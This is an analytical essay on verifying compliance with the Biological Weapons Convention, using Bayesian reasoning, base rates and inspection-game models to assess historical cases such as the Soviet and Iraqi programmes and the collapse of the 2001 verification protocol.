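In 2005 the State Department charged that Russia, which had the means to make biological weapons and some reason to want them, was maintaining an offensive programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the department cited Russia's resistance to giving information about its past and current work, and the former Soviet weapons officials who still held influential posts. Both would be more likely if Russia had a programme. But an observer who initially thought a programme 30 per cent likely would need evidence about 44 times as likely with a programme as without one to reach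 95 per cent. If each of these two facts were three times as likely with a programme, and the two were independent, the observer would reach only 79 per cent. They are probably not independent, because a secretive army that resents outside control might both withhold information and keep those officials in their posts without having a weapons programme. The department may have had stronger evidence that it did not publish, but these two reasons alone would not justify near certainty.

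Incentives have also been a poor guide to how the known violators would behave. An analyst who reasoned from Soviet military needs, or from Gorbachev's cuts to other forces, would have expected the Soviet Union to comply. Incentives and past conduct can justify a strong prior when they all point the same way, as with Kiribati, but usually only a moderate one when they conflict.

### Intelligence and defectors

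The British and American governments became convinced that the Soviet programme existed without inspecting anything, largely because of what the defector Vladimir Pasechnik told them. Evidence like that can have a very large likelihood ratio.

Whether this refutes the fifth step depends partly on what verification means. In arms control, the term usually includes a government's own procedures for gathering and judging evidence, and in that sense much of the work that followed Pasechnik's defection was verification. If the term means only the use of inspectors, his case shows that a government can sometimes do without them.

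Some informants are less reliable, as Curveball showed. To estimate the likelihood ratio of a defector's story, an analyst needs some idea of how often people in the defector's position make up such stories.

Most members of the convention see the accusation but not the intelligence behind it, so they have to ask how often the United States accuses states that are complying. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises an earlier edition of the American report for offering little evidence for its charges. On biological weapons, American officials were right about the Soviet programme, probably wrong about yellow rain, and wrong about Iraq in 2002. Three cases are too few to calculate a rate of false accusations, but they show that it is well above zero.

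Secret sources are better at revealing a programme than at ruling one out. An authentic document can prove that a laboratory makes weapons, but documents can't prove that a large country has no such laboratory. An insider who denies that a programme exists may not know about it, as was probably true of many Soviet officials.

### Assurances that are costly to fake

A promise is better evidence if it is harder for a cheat to make than for a complier. Suppose a government offers to open any laboratory at a day's notice, and that 60 per cent of compliant governments would make this offer but only 10 per cent of cheats would. The likelihood ratio is one sixth, so the offer alone lowers a 30 per cent prior probability of cheating to about 7 per cent.

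But an offer to allow visits is risky for a cheat, and therefore informative, only because another government might accept it and verify the assurance. If other governments had no right to visit, or never used it, cheats would soon make the offer as freely as everyone else.

A visible sacrifice, such as destroying weapons or converting a factory, may also be persuasive without a formal inspection. How persuasive it is depends on what a cheating government would lose by doing the same. The Politburo considered a proposal to destroy the Soviet stocks and keep everything else, which would have looked like disarmament while doing little harm to the programme. Sincere sacrifices can also fail to convince, as the Soviet health minister's complaint about his 1972 tour of converted American laboratories suggests.

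So the claim that verification is needed is still true in a narrower form. To be nearly certain whether a state with both the means and a motive to cheat is complying, an observer needs evidence that would probably have been different if the state had behaved differently. A good defector from that state can supply such evidence of cheating. Near certainty of compliance is harder to justify, because it requires a search that would probably have found a weapons programme if there were one. Inspection is the most dependable way to carry out that search.

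A government can act without being certain. In O'Neill's account, the decision to accuse another state depends on the probability of a violation and on how good or bad each outcome would be. A government that regards a violation as very dangerous and the treaty as worth little should accuse on weaker evidence than one that values the treaty highly. It may be sensible for a government to buy vaccines against a 10 per cent risk, but the purchase is no reason to raise its estimate of that risk.

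### What base rate does the convention offer?

An observer who knows little about a particular state can take a prior from the base rate, which is how often comparable states have broken comparable agreements. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026) counts 189 members. Two of them (about 1 per cent), the Soviet Union and South Africa, are known to have run offensive programmes while they were members.

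The count depends on which states are included. Iraq did most of its weapons work after signing the treaty but before ratifying it. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* says that Iraq violated its commitments as a signatory, and counting Iraq raises the total to three. Accepting the American findings on North Korea's programme and China's earlier one as well gives five violators, or 2.6 per cent.

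Most of the 189 members have never shown any interest in biological weapons, so a violation rate for all of them may be too low for a state that has. Carus, a specialist at the National Defense University, estimates in the presentation *Biological Weapons* (2018) that around two dozen countries had programmes at some time in the past century. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, says "at least 12". Three violators would be about 13 per cent of 24 countries, or 25 per cent of 12.

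| Reference group | Violators counted | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 189 members | Soviet Union and South Africa | 1.1% |
| All 189 members | The same two and Iraq | 1.6% |
| All 189 members | The same three, plus North Korea and China on American findings | 2.6% |
| About 24 states that have had a programme | Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq | 13% |
| 12 states that have had a programme | Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq | 25% |

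The higher figures are partly circular, because the group of states that have had a programme includes every state that broke the treaty by running one and leaves out states that never started one. An observer in 1980 could not have put South Africa in that group, because Project Coast began in 1981. Counting only states that had programmes before they joined removes South Africa and leaves the Soviet Union and Iraq, which are 2 of 24 states, or about 8 per cent. Some of the 24 programmes also ended decades before the convention existed, so they are weak evidence of how often members cheat.

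The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation names seven countries that others still suspect of having offensive programmes, but only four can count towards a rate of defection among the convention's members, because Egypt, Israel and Syria have not joined.

All these figures exclude undiscovered cheating. Carus notes that most past programmes were small, which made them hard to find, and that outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended. Nobody knows what share of violators outsiders discover, but if it were one in five, three known violators would imply fifteen in all, or 8 per cent of the membership.

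The known cases also came to light in unusual circumstances. The Soviet Union was collapsing, apartheid was ending, and Iraq had lost a war. Violators that avoid such upheavals presumably have a better chance of keeping their secrets, so the record is less informative about them.

Another limitation of the rates is that they measure how many members have ever cheated, while governments mostly want to know whether another state is cheating now. The confirmed Soviet and South African programmes ended in the early 1990s. The current rate based on confirmed cases alone is therefore zero, which is not a credible estimate of the true rate.

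A prior of a few per cent seems reasonable for a member chosen at random. A prior between 10 and 25 per cent is easier to defend for a state with a past programme and a capable industry, and the 30 per cent in the worked example would need a specific reason for suspicion. A prior of 90 per cent would need a great deal of evidence about that state.

When cheating is rare, alarms are less reliable than they look. If the inspectors in the example visited all 189 members once, and two were cheating, they should expect about nine false alarms and one real one. A randomly chosen member that set off an alarm would therefore have only about an 11 per cent chance of being a cheat, compared with 84 per cent for the state whose initial probability of cheating was 30 per cent.

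### When missing evidence counts

A clean search is strong evidence of compliance only if the search would probably have detected a violation. Its likelihood ratio is one minus the detection probability, divided by one minus the false alarm probability. With the example's detection probability of 60 per cent and false alarm probability of 5 per cent, the ratio is 0.42. If the detection probability is only 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.95, and a clean search lowers a 30 per cent prior probability of a violation by about one percentage point.

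In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026) reports that the organisation that monitors the global test ban found no event that day matching a nuclear test. The United States replied that China had muffled the explosion. If muffling works well enough, the organisation would probably have found nothing whether or not China had tested a weapon, so its finding is only weak evidence that China did not.

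The United States had seismic evidence as well as a theory of concealment. *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded a small seismic event (magnitude 2.75) at China's test site. An American official called it a "probable explosion" because it resembled past explosions more than earthquakes. China denies the test. The official also said that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to its site as the United States allows near its own in Nevada. If there were closer stations, a lack of signals would be much stronger evidence that China was not testing.

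The Soviet Union was so closed in the 1970s that American agencies would probably have had little evidence of a biological weapons programme there whether or not one existed. Anyone who took the lack of evidence as a sign of compliance was overestimating the agencies' ability to detect a programme.

After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the missing evidence was a stronger reason to doubt the Soviet explanation, because officials could have produced autopsy results and a map of the cases if bad meat had killed the victims.

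The map that Meselson's team eventually made is far more likely if there was a leak than if the cause was bad meat. It is about equally likely whether the leak came from weapons work or vaccine research, because the wind would have carried the spores along the same path either way.

In Iraq, American analysts treated years of fruitless searches as a sign that mobile weapons facilities were well hidden. But a failed search makes the facilities more likely only if searches fail more often when the facilities exist than when they do not. If searches raised false alarms 5 per cent of the time when there were no facilities, they would have to detect real ones less than 5 per cent of the time. The analysts could reasonably have said that the searches were poor and proved little, but not that they were evidence for the facilities.

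The inspections of 2002 and 2003 should have lowered the analysts' confidence slightly. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of finding an existing programme in those few months, and the same 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, someone who was 90 per cent sure of a programme should have dropped to about 87 per cent. That drop would not have justified declaring Iraq disarmed.

Missing evidence cast much more doubt on one of Iraq's claims than on another. Iraq said that its missing growth media had gone to hospitals. If so, some trace of the deliveries should have survived, such as leftover media or paperwork, so the lack of any was strong evidence against the claim. The lack of proof that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991 was much weaker evidence that it still had them, because those records would probably have been missing either way.

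## What changes when the other side knows it is being watched?

In the worked example, the chance that a state is cheating was fixed before any inspector arrived. But a government that expects inspectors may decide against cheating, and one that is already cheating may stop, as Saddam Hussein did when he got rid of his biological weapons in 1991. An observer's prior should therefore depend on the verification system as well as the state, and a better system should usually lower that prior before the inspectors have reported anything.

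### When cheating does not pay

Suppose that a government gains an amount G if it cheats and nobody finds out, loses an amount L if inspectors catch it, and neither gains nor loses by complying. If the detection probability is d, cheating is worth on average:

*(1 − d) × G − d × L*

The government does better by complying when this is less than zero, which means:

*d > G / (G + L)*

If undetected cheating is worth 4 to a state and the penalty for getting caught is 1, inspectors need a detection probability above 80 per cent to deter it, so inspectors who would catch three violations in four will fail. Raising the penalty to 16 lowers the threshold to 20 per cent, and inspectors who would catch only one violation in four can then deter cheating.

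A small gain from cheating, like a heavy penalty, lowers the chance of detection needed to deter it. If G is 1 and L is 4, a 20 per cent chance is again enough. This is probably the best defence of the weak procedures that American officials accepted in 1971, since they thought biological weapons had little value. But deterring even a small temptation requires some chance of detection and some penalty, and the convention provided very little of either.

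A government tempted to cheat decides based on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. It will cheat despite good inspections if it overrates its own secrecy, but even weak inspections will deter it if it believes they are effective. It also has to consider the risk of detection over the whole life of the programme. A 10 per cent chance each year becomes about 65 per cent over ten years, if the years are independent, although the government may enjoy some of its gains before it is caught.

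False alarms weaken deterrence, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has less to lose by cheating. Suppose a false accusation harms a compliant state as much as a true one harms a cheat. If G is the gain from undetected cheating, L is the loss from being accused, and f is the false alarm rate, deterrence requires a detection probability above (G + f × L) / (G + L). With G at 4 and L at 16, a 5 per cent false alarm rate raises the requirement only from 20 to 24 per cent, but a 50 per cent rate raises it to 60 per cent.

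### Partners who can be deterred and partners who cannot

A government seldom knows how much its treaty partner would gain by cheating. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, dealt with this by assigning probabilities to three types of partner. A violator cheats whatever the inspectors do, a complier never cheats, and a deterrable state would like to cheat but complies if the verification system makes cheating not worth the risk.

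Verification can change the prior probability that a state is cheating. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that a state is a violator, a 27 per cent chance that it is deterrable and a 70 per cent chance that it is a complier. Without verification, both a violator and a deterrable state would cheat, so the prior is 30 per cent, as in the earlier example. With a system good enough to deter, only a violator would cheat, and the prior falls to 3 per cent. If the system isn't quite good enough to deter, the prior stays at 30 per cent.

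Weissenberger, who worked at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had in mind a treaty that limits the size of underground nuclear tests. The inspecting country estimates the size of each test from imprecise measurements and challenges its partner when an estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but produces more false alarms.

If a partner can be deterred, the best threshold is the most lenient one that still deters it. A stricter threshold would only add false alarms, since the partner is already complying. But the designer has to estimate where deterrence fails, and if the threshold is even slightly too lenient, the partner will violate. Weissenberger therefore thinks it natural to leave a margin by setting the threshold somewhat stricter than the estimate.

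He also asks when it is best not to verify at all. Suppose the partner is certainly not a violator. Verification then harms the inspecting country only through false alarms, since the model leaves out the cost of employing inspectors. Without verification, the country suffers an unchallenged violation if its partner is deterrable. If a false alarm does half as much harm as an unchallenged violation, and the system raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time, verification does more harm than good when the partner has less than a 2.5 per cent chance of being deterrable.

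Even then, doing nothing is strictly the best policy only if challenging a violation would repair none of the damage. If a challenge would repair some of it, the country should keep a lenient check that catches the clearest violations and stop trying to deter the others. At the opposite extreme, when the partner is very likely to be a violator, the best policy in the model is to challenge everything, which amounts to having no treaty.

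Weissenberger noted that some American specialists had begun to argue for less verification because the Soviet Union seemed less threatening, and that his model supported them if the partner was probably a complier. His paper is dated January 1991, when Mikhail Gorbachev was still denying that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed. The model takes the probability that the partner is a complier as an input, and the friendlier relations of 1991 were a poor reason to set it high for biological weapons.

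### Why a better system can leave more doubt

Suppose a verification system detects 90 per cent of violations and raises false alarms at 3 per cent of compliant states. An alarm is strong evidence of cheating, because a cheating state is 30 times as likely as a compliant one to set it off. But if the system has also deterred most potential cheats, so that only 3 per cent of states cheat, the probability that a state which sets off an alarm is cheating is just 48 per cent. Among 1,000 such states, 30 would cheat and 27 of those would set off an alarm, as would about 29 of the 970 that complied.

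| | If nobody is deterred | If most cheats are deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 30% | 3% |
| After an alarm | 93% | 48% |
| After a clean inspection | 4% | 0.3% |

The observer in the right-hand column has a harder decision after an alarm but is in a much better position overall, because there is a tenth as much cheating. The obvious next step is to check again by a different method. A second alarm of the same strength, if independent of the first, would raise the probability of cheating to about 97 per cent.

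O'Neill proved that a better test can leave the observer less sure of a violation after a guilty signal, even when both sides act sensibly. In his model, the inspected state knows how tempted it is to cheat and the observer does not. In his main example, the original test signals guilt 30 per cent of the time when there is a violation and 20 per cent when there is none. For the better test, the rates are 76 and 10 per cent. The better test lowers the probability of cheating, before the observer sees any result, from 53 to 12 per cent. After a guilty signal, the probability of a violation is 50 per cent with the better test, compared with 63 per cent with the original. After an innocent signal, it is 3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent.

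O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who judged verification by how little ambiguity it left. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, the administration's first arms control director, had promised to seek provisions that would limit ambiguous situations. O'Neill thought this was the wrong standard because verification is meant to deter violations and avoid false alarms, and a government can do better at both even if the remaining cases are harder to judge.

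A better system doesn't always reduce cheating either. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved test cuts the false alarm rate from 20 to 10 per cent but detects hardly any more violations. The observer responds by accusing less readily. The other state expects this, so the probability of cheating rises slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both governments still prefer the new test, mainly because it leads to fewer false accusations.

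The same reasoning applies to a flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979, which looked like a nuclear explosion. Some people doubted that it was a secret test because the sea there was too rough for one, but a government might have chosen the place because nobody would suspect it. O'Neill shows that the doubters are right within his model. If cheating becomes harder, it becomes less likely, and the observer should ask for more evidence before accusing anyone. The rough sea therefore counted against a test, although strong enough evidence could have outweighed it.

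### Inspection as a game

Mathematicians call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a contest between an inspector and an inspected party that may want to break a legal obligation and chooses strategically whether to do so. An earlier survey, *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), treats it as an extension of statistical testing. Unlike the subject of an ordinary statistical test, a government might change its behaviour to suit the test.

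The subject grew out of the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Under either limit, an inspector who used a visit to check one suspicious tremor would have fewer left to deter a real test later.

Melvin Dresher analysed the problem in 1962. In his game, an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspected state can count how many visits are left. The smallest case has one visit and two periods. If the inspector always visits in the same period, the state will cheat in the other, so the inspector has to be unpredictable.

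von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the solution when a successful violation is worth 1 to the state and getting caught costs it 1. The inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of one third. The state should cheat in the first period with the same probability, and should cheat in the second only if the visit has already taken place. Multiplying these out, the state gets away with a violation four times in nine, the inspector catches it once in nine, and in the other four cases nothing happens.

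Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that the inspector can do better by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and sticking to them. If the state knows that the chance of a visit in the first period is slightly above one third, it prefers to comply until the visit has been used. It then cheats only after a first-period visit, so it cheats about one time in three, compared with five in nine when the inspector doesn't commit to any odds.

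O'Neill doubts that governments can make such commitments. Some of these models require the inspecting side to accuse its partner on evidence it finds unconvincing, and by then a sensible government would rather stay silent and save the treaty. The objection is weaker against a promise to choose inspection dates at random, which an international inspectorate could keep by drawing lots. Weissenberger's lenient threshold depends on a similar commitment, because a government whose partner is already complying will be tempted to stop checking.

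Dresher's game also assumes that an inspector who arrives during a violation always detects it, and that detection ends the game. Neither assumption is safe for biological weapons, as UNSCOM found at Al Hakam. Later versions of the game allow for missed violations and false alarms, but they all still assume that the inspector knows roughly where to look. A quota of visits does little to deter work at a site the inspectors don't know about.

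### What follows detection

In all these models somebody punishes a state that gets caught. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, questioned this in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a 1960 study for the RAND Corporation. He argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He made the point again the next year in an article, "After Detection—What?"

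Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, summarises the argument. Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, because "memory is so short". He divided military responses into restorative measures, which bring back the situation that existed before the treaty, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than it was then. Restoration is a poor deterrent because a cheat who fails loses only what it spent on the programme. L is therefore small, and inspectors need the 80 per cent detection probability of the first example. Punishment can bring the requirement down to 20 per cent, but the violator knows that punishing it costs the injured country money and risks an arms race.

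The convention's history mostly supports his view. Britain and the United States responded to Pasechnik's evidence of the Soviet programme with private protests. The National Institute for Public Policy (August 2026), an American research group, complained in a paper sceptical of arms control that Washington is "typically loath" to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That is a partisan judgement of American policy in general, but it fits the Soviet case well.

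Roberts replies that governments have more ways to respond than they had in 1961. Many treaties now have their own compliance bodies, and the Security Council can impose sanctions, as it did on Iraq with considerable effect. An American negotiator said sanctions helped bring about the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea. But Roberts also observes that states rarely do much about violations that don't threaten them, and that American allies had grown sceptical of American evidence, partly because of the yellow rain affair. Russia's veto also limits his answer, because it prevents the Council from punishing Russia.

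Detection is useful even if the violator goes unpunished. A country that learns of a biological weapons programme can stockpile vaccines and train its doctors, which reduces what the violator can gain by using the weapons. Iklé was writing mainly about nuclear tests, where this sort of defence is much harder.

### Treaties that ask for little

States keep most of their arms control agreements, which is puzzling if punishment is so uncertain. The International Group on Global Security's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) concluded that most of these treaties were generally working, although responses to violations had been inconsistent and not always effective. Some scholars infer from records like this that enforcement isn't very important.

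George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that governments tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore show only that the treaties were undemanding. A treaty that required real sacrifice would create a stronger temptation to cheat and would need stronger enforcement.

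The United States had already given up biological weapons when it signed the convention, so its later compliance is little evidence of what the treaty achieved. The same is true of the many members that never wanted the weapons. This is another reason to be careful with the base rate of 1 to 3 per cent for the whole membership. Most of those states gave up nothing, so their compliance is little evidence of how a state would behave if it had to give up something it values.

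The treaty may still be useful despite the warning. A promise that requires no sacrifice from most members may restrain a few, and it gives the others grounds to object when a member breaks it. Some agreements have also required major changes and largely achieved them. By 2007, according to the International Group on Global Security, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe had eliminated more than 80,000 items of military equipment. That treaty had extensive verification, which supports the claim that demanding agreements need strong arrangements to back them.

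### Two states that would both rather comply

States may cheat out of fear as well as for gain, as Robert Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Each government may prefer that both comply, but complying alone is dangerous. If it suspects the other of arming, it may arm in self-defence, which the other will see as confirming its own suspicion. Andrew Kydd (2005), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, works out how much each side has to trust the other before cooperation is worth the risk.

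Suppose two governments each value mutual compliance at 3, cheating on a compliant partner at 2, mutual cheating at 1, and complying while the other cheats at −3. Each would rather comply than cheat on a compliant partner. But a government that thinks its partner will comply with probability t can expect 6t − 3 from complying and t + 1 from cheating, so it should comply only if t is above 80 per cent. If each thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to comply, both will cheat and end up worse off than if both had complied.

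Threatening such governments with punishment addresses only part of the problem, because they need reassurance. Kydd argues that a state can reassure others by taking a step that an aggressive state would lose too much by copying. Monitoring can also help by giving early warning. If warning reduces the harm from complying alone from −3 to 0, each government in the example needs to be only 50 per cent confident that the other will comply.

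Fear is a weaker explanation of biological cheating than of most arms races. Unlike tanks, which can defend a country against its neighbour's tanks, a stock of anthrax does not protect anyone from anthrax. It helps defend a state only through the threat of retaliation, which the Soviet Union could already make with nuclear weapons. Fear also does little to explain why the Soviet programme survived the better relations of the Gorbachev years. It may matter more for a state without nuclear weapons that suspects a hostile neighbour.

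### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments resist monitoring, even if enough of it would remove the need for trust, because inspectors learn too much. Access that would show whether a state is secretly arming may also show how to attack it. In their model, an agreement must let the monitoring side detect cheating without giving it so much of an advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

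Without the second requirement, the two sides in the model can always reach an agreement with imperfect monitoring, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that arms control is rare more because exposure is dangerous than because cheating is hard to detect.

The evidence includes the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers could limit battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections. British officials opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

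In Iraq, the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. An inspector who could rule out weapons in those places would also have learned how to find him. Saddam had reason to fear this, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites.

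A government that knows it is being watched may refuse access for reasons unrelated to weapons. Many American officials took Iraqi obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but an Iraqi government with no weapons would have had nearly as much reason to keep inspectors out of the president's private quarters. The obstruction was therefore not much more likely if Iraq had weapons than if it had none. A refusal is stronger evidence of weapons when the site holds no other secrets.

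Coe and Vaynman may put too much weight on this one fear in the Iraqi case. They write that without it, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse the most intrusive inspections and the war would have been avoided. Saddam also wanted to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons, which may have been another reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman consider that explanation mistaken, but Saddam could have had both motives.

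Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that avoid this problem. In the talks on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty had narrower rules. American negotiators devised a sensor for one Soviet factory that could show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Politics also mattered, because Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later book, which argues that political upheaval inside a country can make arms control possible.

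Another solution is a neutral inspectorate that reports whether a state is complying and keeps everything else confidential. Both sides would have to trust the inspectorate, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gave every government a reason to distrust one.

Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst for weapons that a state can make quickly, in small facilities and at many possible sites, with equipment that resembles civilian equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) adds that governments want to limit the military uses of a technology without losing the civilian ones. Biological weapons are close to the hardest case on both counts. An inspector would need access to many laboratories, most of which have legitimate secrets to protect.

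## Can compliance with a biological weapons ban be verified?

After the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, the convention's members asked a group of government experts whether any scientific method could check compliance. The group, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), was to leave politics aside and consider only which methods could work.

### What VEREX found

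VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Twelve did not require entering a suspected laboratory. Governments could read a country's scientific papers and laws, collect data on its trade and production, share information with each other, arrange exchanges of scientists, and require declarations. They could watch a site from space, the air or nearby. Inspectors could take samples outside the fence, observe the site from there, or check records kept elsewhere.

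The other nine measures put people or instruments inside the site. Foreign scientists could come on agreed visits. Inspectors could question staff, look around, check for important equipment, audit the books, take samples and have doctors examine the workers. They could also leave instruments or other inspectors at the site to monitor it permanently.

The VEREX experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could separate banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would put trade secrets at risk. They described the measures' strengths and weaknesses but did not rank them or estimate detection and false alarm rates. They did not think any single measure could settle whether a state was complying. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) reports that VEREX expected combinations of measures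 to strengthen the convention, but warned that some of the necessary equipment was still in development or hard to buy.

A single measure can fail to show whether a state is breaking the treaty. A satellite can photograph a new building but can't show what the work inside is for. Testing a sample can identify an organism, but a vaccine maker may have a good reason to keep the same one. In 1994 a committee of the BWC Special Conference, which met to consider the VEREX report, noted that the report left technical questions open, including which agents mattered and in what types and quantities. Without answers, two inspectors could agree on what was in a freezer but disagree about whether it broke the treaty.

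Combining verification measures helps if one catches what another misses. Suppose that two measures each catch 40 per cent of cheating states. Together they still catch only 40 per cent if both catch the same states, but they catch 64 per cent if they are independent.

An alarm is also more convincing when independent measures agree. If both measures raise an alarm, a 30 per cent prior probability of a violation rises to about 96 per cent, compared with 77 per cent after a single alarm. UNSCOM built its case against Iraq in a similar way, comparing export records with hospital use and with what was left in the warehouse.

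### The protocol

The special conference set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would bind the states that joined it. The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the talks as diplomats, point out that checks on compliance were only one part of the resulting package, although people often call it a verification protocol. The other parts were definitions, better confidence-building measures, and help with peaceful biology. Many developing countries wanted that help in return for accepting checks.

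Each member would have declared its biodefence programme and its most relevant laboratories and factories. Staff from a new international organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and asked about gaps in the declarations. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspected attack or facility.

Investigating a facility would have required a majority on the organisation's governing council. This would have been a large change because it would have bypassed the Security Council and its vetoes. The random visits were much weaker, since the host would have decided how much the visitors saw.

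Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets. A draft passage on declarations, attached to the BWC Ad Hoc Group's March 1997 report, had brackets around the deadline, the organisation that would receive the declarations, and the word "verification". Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones in the last version of the full text, from 2001.

Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who chaired the talks, tried to end the arguments in 2001 by writing a compromise text without the brackets. Several governments disliked it. In May, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for negotiations to resume on the old text.

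### Why the United States rejected it

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the group that the United States could not support the protocol. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a government that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Officials worried about exposing biodefence work, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared that visitors would steal their commercial secrets.

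The objections that visitors would learn too little and that they would learn too much can both be true. A visitor to a vaccine factory could see a valuable production process without finding out whether the government had a weapons laboratory elsewhere.

Industry had been more helpful over chemical weapons. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector in Iraq whom Revill and colleagues quote, thinks chemical companies accepted inspection partly out of "historical guilt" about their industry's involvement with the weapons. Biotechnology companies had no such history and never accepted routine inspections.

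Western governments expressed disappointment at the American decision, and some non-aligned governments were much harsher. The best reply to Mahley is that he should have compared the protocol with the existing convention, which has no inspectors. American officials had used a similar argument in 1971, when they accepted a treaty with weak procedures because the likely alternative was no treaty.

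The 1972 convention placed almost no burden on the United States, whereas the protocol would have placed a real burden on companies and laboratories that were complying. Governments might also have been too reassured by a visit that found no violations. These are reasonable grounds for wanting a better or less burdensome protocol, but weaker grounds for ending the talks without offering another way to check compliance.

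The United States doesn't deserve all the blame for the collapse. Its concerns surprised few other delegations, and some major powers partly shared them. Most Western governments had already replaced the word "verification" with talk of enhancing confidence in compliance. Even if the United States had accepted Tóth's text, the governments that wanted to return to the old text might have prevented agreement.

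### How much the checks might have shown

Nobody knows what detection rates the protocol would have achieved, so the figures below are guesses, meant to be fair to both sides. They assume a 30 per cent prior probability that a state is cheating. An alarm is any result that suggests a violation.

| Check | Alarm if cheating | Alarm if complying | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
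|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration compared with other governments' information | 20% | 4% | 26% | 68% |
| Random visit to a declared site | 15% | 5% | 28% | 56% |
| Investigation of a suspected site | 50% | 5% | 18% | 81% |
| All three, counting any alarm | 66% | 13% | 14% | 68% |

On these figures, Mahley was largely right about random visits. A clean visit, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, offers little reassurance because a cheating government would probably not put its weapons work where it had invited visitors.

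His objection is less convincing against investigations. An alarm at a suspected site would be ten times as likely if the state were cheating as if it were complying, and even a clean result would noticeably lower the probability of cheating. But investigators need to know where to look, so they depend on intelligence, a defector or a gap in a declaration. Declarations are poor evidence of compliance, but they commit a government to a list that later information can contradict, which is probably the best argument for them.

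The bottom row shows that the three checks together catch more cheats than any one of them, but also raise more false alarms. An alarm from an unspecified check is therefore less convincing than one from an investigation alone, so inspectors would need to report which check raised the alarm.

Trial inspections provide a little evidence. In the 1990s British officials held practice inspections at commercial plants and government laboratories, and reported that inspectors could do useful work while the hosts protected their secrets. Their findings help to answer the American worry about trade secrets, although inspectors from a host's own country are less threatening than foreign ones.

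The trials were less informative about detection, because the hosts had no weapons programmes to hide. An exercise at a compliant site can show how often inspectors raise false alarms. To estimate how often inspectors would detect violations, organisers would have to set up some sites to look like real violations, without the inspectors knowing which ones.

### A binding treaty

Many non-aligned governments still want to resume negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for almost 20 years, also favours a legal instrument with enforceable measures and effective verification. Writing for CBW Events at the end of the 2022 review conference, he asked whether to go back to either of the 2001 drafts.

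Refusing inspectors is stronger evidence of cheating when a treaty requires states to admit them. Suppose that visits are voluntary, and that 60 per cent of cheating governments and 40 per cent of compliant ones decline them. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 30 per cent prior probability of cheating to only 39 per cent. If a treaty made visits compulsory, perhaps 30 per cent of cheating governments and 2 per cent of compliant ones would still refuse. The likelihood ratio would then be 15, and a refusal would raise the probability of cheating from 30 per cent to about 87 per cent.

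The advantage applies only to states that join. Governments with secret programmes could stay out, and other governments could not infer much from that, because the United States refused to join in 2001 for reasons that a state without biological weapons could also have.

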